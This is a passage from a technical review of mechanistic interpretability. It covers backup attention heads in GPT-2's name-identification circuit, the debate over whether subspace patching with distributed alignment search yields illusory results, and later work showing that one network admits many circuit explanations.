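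Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, each layer refines the answer represented so far in the residual stream, so a later head performs a task only if earlier components haven't already done it. Consistent with this, some heads contribute less when an experimenter adds their own output to their input. But the heads that attend to the previous token don't appear to have backups, and the hypothesis fits poorly with circuits whose heads depend on one another in sequence.

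Some of the eight backup heads were active from the start. According to Wang and colleagues, four already behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to both names and copied both. A head that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount leaves the logit difference unchanged, so it can look idle by that measure while strongly affecting the model's output.

Wang and colleagues proposed a completeness test to detect backup components that a circuit leaves out. A circuit is complete if removing any set of its heads has about the same effect on the circuit alone as on the whole model. Their circuit passed for randomly chosen sets and for whole classes of heads. But when they searched for sets that would fail, they found some for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 logits, compared with a normal logit difference of 3.56.

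### A direction that switches on a dormant pathway

Instead of a single neuron, researchers often patch a direction v, written as a list of weights, one per neuron, and scaled to have length 1. If c(b) is the neurons' activity on the prompt that receives the patch and c(s) their activity on the prompt that supplies it, then

patched activity = c(b) + (v · c(s) − v · c(b)) · v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains v until the patch changes the model's output as a hypothesis predicts.

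Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction v can change a model's output even if the model doesn't use v. The patch works only if activity along v differs between the prompts and later layers are sensitive to v, but separate parts of v can meet these two conditions. A causally disconnected part can differ between the prompts without affecting the output, while a dormant part can affect the output but stays the same on all normal inputs.

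Their toy network has an input x and three internal units: n1 = x, n2 = 0 and n3 = x. Its output is 2·n2 + n3, which equals x. The table shows the results of patching activity from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1.

| Patched | n1, n2, n3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| n3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| n1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| n2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| n1 and n2, each in full | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
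| The direction halfway between n1 and n2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The network passes its input to the output through n3, yet patching the direction halfway between n1 and n2 has exactly the same effect as patching n3. Along this direction, the two runs differ only in n1, which is disconnected from the output. The patch adds half of this difference to n2, which affects the output but is never activated by any input.

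Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that signals to the name movers whether the right name came first or second in the sentence. They searched the neurons of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little to the task, and the residual stream after that layer. The scores below are the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

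| Patched | Neurons of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activity at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the neuron layer, most of the effect depended on activity that can't reach the output, and patching the whole layer slightly favoured the right name. In the residual stream, the disconnected part made little difference. (There, "disconnected" means only that the name movers' queries can't read it.)

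This problem can arise in any neuron layer. Layer 8 has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 independent directions are disconnected from its output. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones.

Researchers have made GPT-2 XL change facts, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome, by patching directions that lost their effect when the part disconnected from the model's output was removed. This may explain why editing a model's weights can change a fact even in layers that don't seem to store it.

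### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They showed that if the disconnected part is removed, the test also rejects n3, the unit that carries the signal in the toy network. Raising n3 by 2 while lowering n2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so part of the n3 direction counts as disconnected. Without that part, the patch from x = 5 produces an output of 1.8 instead of 5 and has only 20% of its original effect.

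This is a good objection to relying on that test alone, but it doesn't explain why patching all of layer 8's neurons fails to reproduce the effect of patching one direction through them. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that calling one direction in the toy network faithful and another dormant is artificial, because a different choice of axes would swap them. In GPT-2, axes that did this would have to mix layer 8's neurons with other components.

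Wu and colleagues also argued that DAS had failed to find anything in the neuron layer, since the patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They distrust the percentage of logit difference removed, because a drop in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50%. But in this task GPT-2 typically starts out strongly favouring the right name. Removing 46.7% of a typical logit difference reduces the odds in favour of that name from about 35 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1, which is a large effect even though the answer stays the same.

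Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so training could have found a direction that just produces the other answer. Wu and colleagues would train on many examples and test on new ones, as Makelov and colleagues did for the names.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what a successful patch is evidence for. Wu and colleagues regard the dormant pathway as a fact about the geometry of the network, and it does show that someone can control the output from that location. It doesn't show that the model controls its own output that way. Atticus Geiger, one of the reply's authors, is also an author of the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

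### When a part does more than the whole

In *Whose Effect Is It?* (November 2026), Tanyel and Ayvaz returned to the dispute and asked more generally how part of a component's activity can have a larger effect than all of it. They proved that if one splits the activity into perpendicular parts and patches each separately, the changes in output sum to the change from patching everything at once. The result is approximate because it assumes that the output responds roughly linearly to changes.

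Patching a part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the toy network, patching the direction halfway between n1 and n2 raises the output by 4, and patching the perpendicular direction in the same plane lowers it by 4, so patching n1 and n2 in full leaves it unchanged.

DAS tends to find such parts because its usual training objective keeps rewarding a bigger effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested it on the last internal state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as changing the whole input. In a small Qwen model judging a film review, patching one direction found by DAS moved the answer three times as far as changing the whole input did. Training DAS to match the effect of changing the whole input, instead of maximising the effect of its own patch, removed most of the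 excess across fourteen models. DAS also found effects at places earlier in the network where patching the whole state had no significant effect.

They recommend reporting the effect of patching everything alongside the effect of patching any learned direction. Patching the direction in GPT-2's neuron layer has an effect about 55 percentage points larger than patching the whole layer, and even the successful direction in the residual stream exceeds the full patch by 17 points. A bigger effect therefore isn't better evidence that the model uses a direction. But an excess doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction either, because two parts that the model uses can also cancel, as a name mover and a suppressing head do.

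### Many explanations for one network

Even when an intervention works as intended, its result may fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR. They then ran every possible circuit inside it with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

They next tried to describe each unit as a logic gate by dividing its activity into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. A unit's label always had to follow from the labels of the units feeding it. In the two-unit XOR network from the first section, the unit h1 takes the values 0, 1 and 2. It is an OR gate if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and an AND gate if the cut-off is between 1 and 2. Only OR is consistent, because if both h1 and h2 were AND gates, the inputs (0,0) and (0,1) would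 get the same labels but need different outputs.

Larger networks allow more interpretations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each. Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and used interchange interventions to look for its steps in the network. They tried only two algorithms, yet 159 ways of matching them to the network passed every test.

These numbers depend on how explanations are counted. Two circuits that differ by one harmless unit count as two explanations, and a circuit that works with everything else deleted may do little in the intact network, like a backup head. Ablations in the intact network could rule out some of the 85 circuits. The 159 matches are harder to dismiss because they had already passed intervention tests.

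It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond tiny networks and logic gates. Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several gates at once, up to four, lowered the number, and language models learn far more tasks. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues' work on copying in language models suggests that many circuits can share one underlying mechanism, so finding many circuits doesn't always mean there are many rival explanations.

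Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, dropped the usual restriction to directions and allowed any mapping, however complicated, between a network's activity and the steps of an algorithm. They proved that, under mild conditions, any algorithm then matches any network perfectly. They assumed, among other things, that every layer gives different inputs different internal states. Roughly speaking, a flexible enough mapping can then recover the input from the activity and compute the algorithm's next step itself. In experiments that included the names task, they got nearly perfect interchange accuracy even from networks with random weights.

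They accept that the proof resembles overfitting, in which a method memorises its examples, but their mappings also worked on new data. They advise allowing only linear mappings if there is good reason to think the network stores the concept linearly, and otherwise weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

A linear mapping is not a complete safeguard, though. Makelov and colleagues' dormant pathway used a single direction, which is as simple as a linear mapping can be. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that Sutter and colleagues found linear mappings whose interchange accuracy was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy at the task, which suggests that the mapping had learned part of the task. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the network gives some idea of how much of a score the mapping can produce without using anything the network has learned.
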